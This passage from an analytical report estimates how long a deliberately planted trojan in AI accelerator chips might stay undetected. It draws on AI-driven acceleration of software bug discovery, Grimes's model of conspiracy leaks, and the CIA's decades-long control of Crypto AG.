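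Software flaws are also easier to look for than chip trojans. Both differences suggest that a trojan would stay hidden longer than BUSBY's flaws. But those flaws were ordinary programming mistakes, while a trojan is planted deliberately. It could be discovered sooner if it differs from the designer's layout file or if someone who helped plant it talks.

### How AI has changed the pace of discovery

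Ablon and Bogart's data end in 2016, and the chance that a software flaw stays hidden has probably fallen sharply since then. One example is Firefox, among the browsers that Axelrod and Iliev used as evidence of high persistence. Mozilla fixed 17 to 31 security bugs a month in it during 2025, according to a chart republished by the programmer Simon Willison. In April 2026, it fixed 423. The heise online article *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April as in the previous two years* attributes most of the increase to Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview and reports that some of the flaws were more than 15 years old.

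Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used the same model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month, not only in Firefox but across important software. Checking, reporting and fixing flaws became the main limit, rather than finding them.

Different people now also find the same flaw at nearly the same time. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for Linux. Tarreau said the reports had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years, and that he was seeing duplicates daily, which had never happened before. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, now tells anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day.

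Bagnall (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are reported more than once. This is much higher than RAND's 5.7%, but it covers only flaws that someone had already reported, and it isn't a yearly rate of discovery for hidden flaws.

The duplicates also suggest that researchers with similar AI tools share blind spots.

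A λ measured today may be far too low for the later years of a chip's service, so an attacker who inserts a trojan in 2026 would have to guess what inspectors could do in the early 2030s. Suppose λ is 0.01 in the first year. If it doesn't change, the trojan has a 94% chance of staying hidden for six years. That chance falls to 81% if λ grows by 50% a year, and to 53% if it doubles every year.

These growth rates are assumptions, and progress in software may not carry over to chips, because someone still has to open and image them. The risk of discovery is probably rising fastest for a trojan in the original design, because the designer already has a digital copy and can use AI to search it repeatedly.

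### Leaks by people who know

RAND's figures cover flaws that someone found and made public. Clary (2017) points out in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that the figures don't address the theft of hacking tools, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers released.

The risk that someone leaks a chip trojan depends on how many people know about it. If N people know, and each has a small chance p of revealing it in a year, leaks add about N × p to λ. The number of chips doesn't affect this risk, because the same twenty conspirators could put a trojan in a thousand chips or 5 million.

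The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate p in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He put the chance that a secret comes out within t years at

1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

If each person has a chance p of exposing the secret in a year, the chance that all N people keep quiet for that year is (1 − p)^N. Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets: the NSA's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee syphilis study, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. For PRISM he used 30,000 people and about six years, which gave a p of about four in a million. For the FBI case he used 500 people and a similar length of time, which gave about 245 in a million.

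The following table applies both rates to a trojan that has to stay secret for six years.

| People who know | Stays secret, PRISM rate | Stays secret, FBI rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.98% | 98.5% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 93% |
| 500 | 98.8% | 50% |

An attacker could involve about 9,300 people at the PRISM rate, but only about 155 at the FBI rate, before leaks alone exceeded the limit of 3.7% a year. This range is so wide that the model is of little use for predicting whether a particular secret will come out.

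Critics have found several problems with Grimes's model. Its sample contains only secrets that came out, which makes p too high. But the PRISM estimate counts 30,000 people, roughly the NSA's whole staff, and most of them probably knew nothing about the program. If only 300 knew, p would be about a hundred times higher. When N shrinks as participants die, the formula also allows the total chance of exposure to fall over time, which is impossible. Grimes published a correction.

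It also treats everyone as equally likely to talk. A bribed engineer at a foundry, a loyal intelligence officer and a manager who is about to lose their job have very different reasons to talk. More ambitious attacks also involve more people. One engineer might be able to insert the trojan, but using it for espionage requires people to collect the data, analyze it and pass on the results for years.

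The Swiss company Crypto AG, which sold encryption machines to governments around the world, shows how long such a secret can last. In February 2020, Greg Miller reported in the *Washington Post*, working with the German broadcaster ZDF, that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its products so they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued until 2018.

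The secret came close to exposure several times. According to Miller, the company fired an engineer in 1977 after he apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. Argentina grew suspicious after the Falklands War in 1982, but a company expert reassured its officials. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992, and the *Baltimore Sun* described the rigging in 1995. Many governments kept buying the machines anyway. The conclusive evidence came in 2020 from the intelligence services' internal histories, not from examination of a machine.

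Crypto AG's secret lasted 50 years by a strict definition of exposure, although newspaper readers could have known about it after 25. A secret has about a 16% chance of lasting 50 years at λ = 0.037, and about a one in 22,000 chance at λ = 0.2. But Crypto AG is famous because its secret lasted so long, so we can't use it to estimate how long such operations usually last.

An attacker would struggle to repeat this with accelerators. The CIA and its partner owned the company, so they could choose its managers, dismiss an inconvenient engineer and reassure a suspicious customer, none of which a spy at a foundry could do. Accelerators also become obsolete in much less time than Crypto AG's secret took to come out. To keep spying for 50 years, an attacker would have to get a trojan into successive generations, and each attempt would give the designer another chance to notice and might let more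 people in on the secret.
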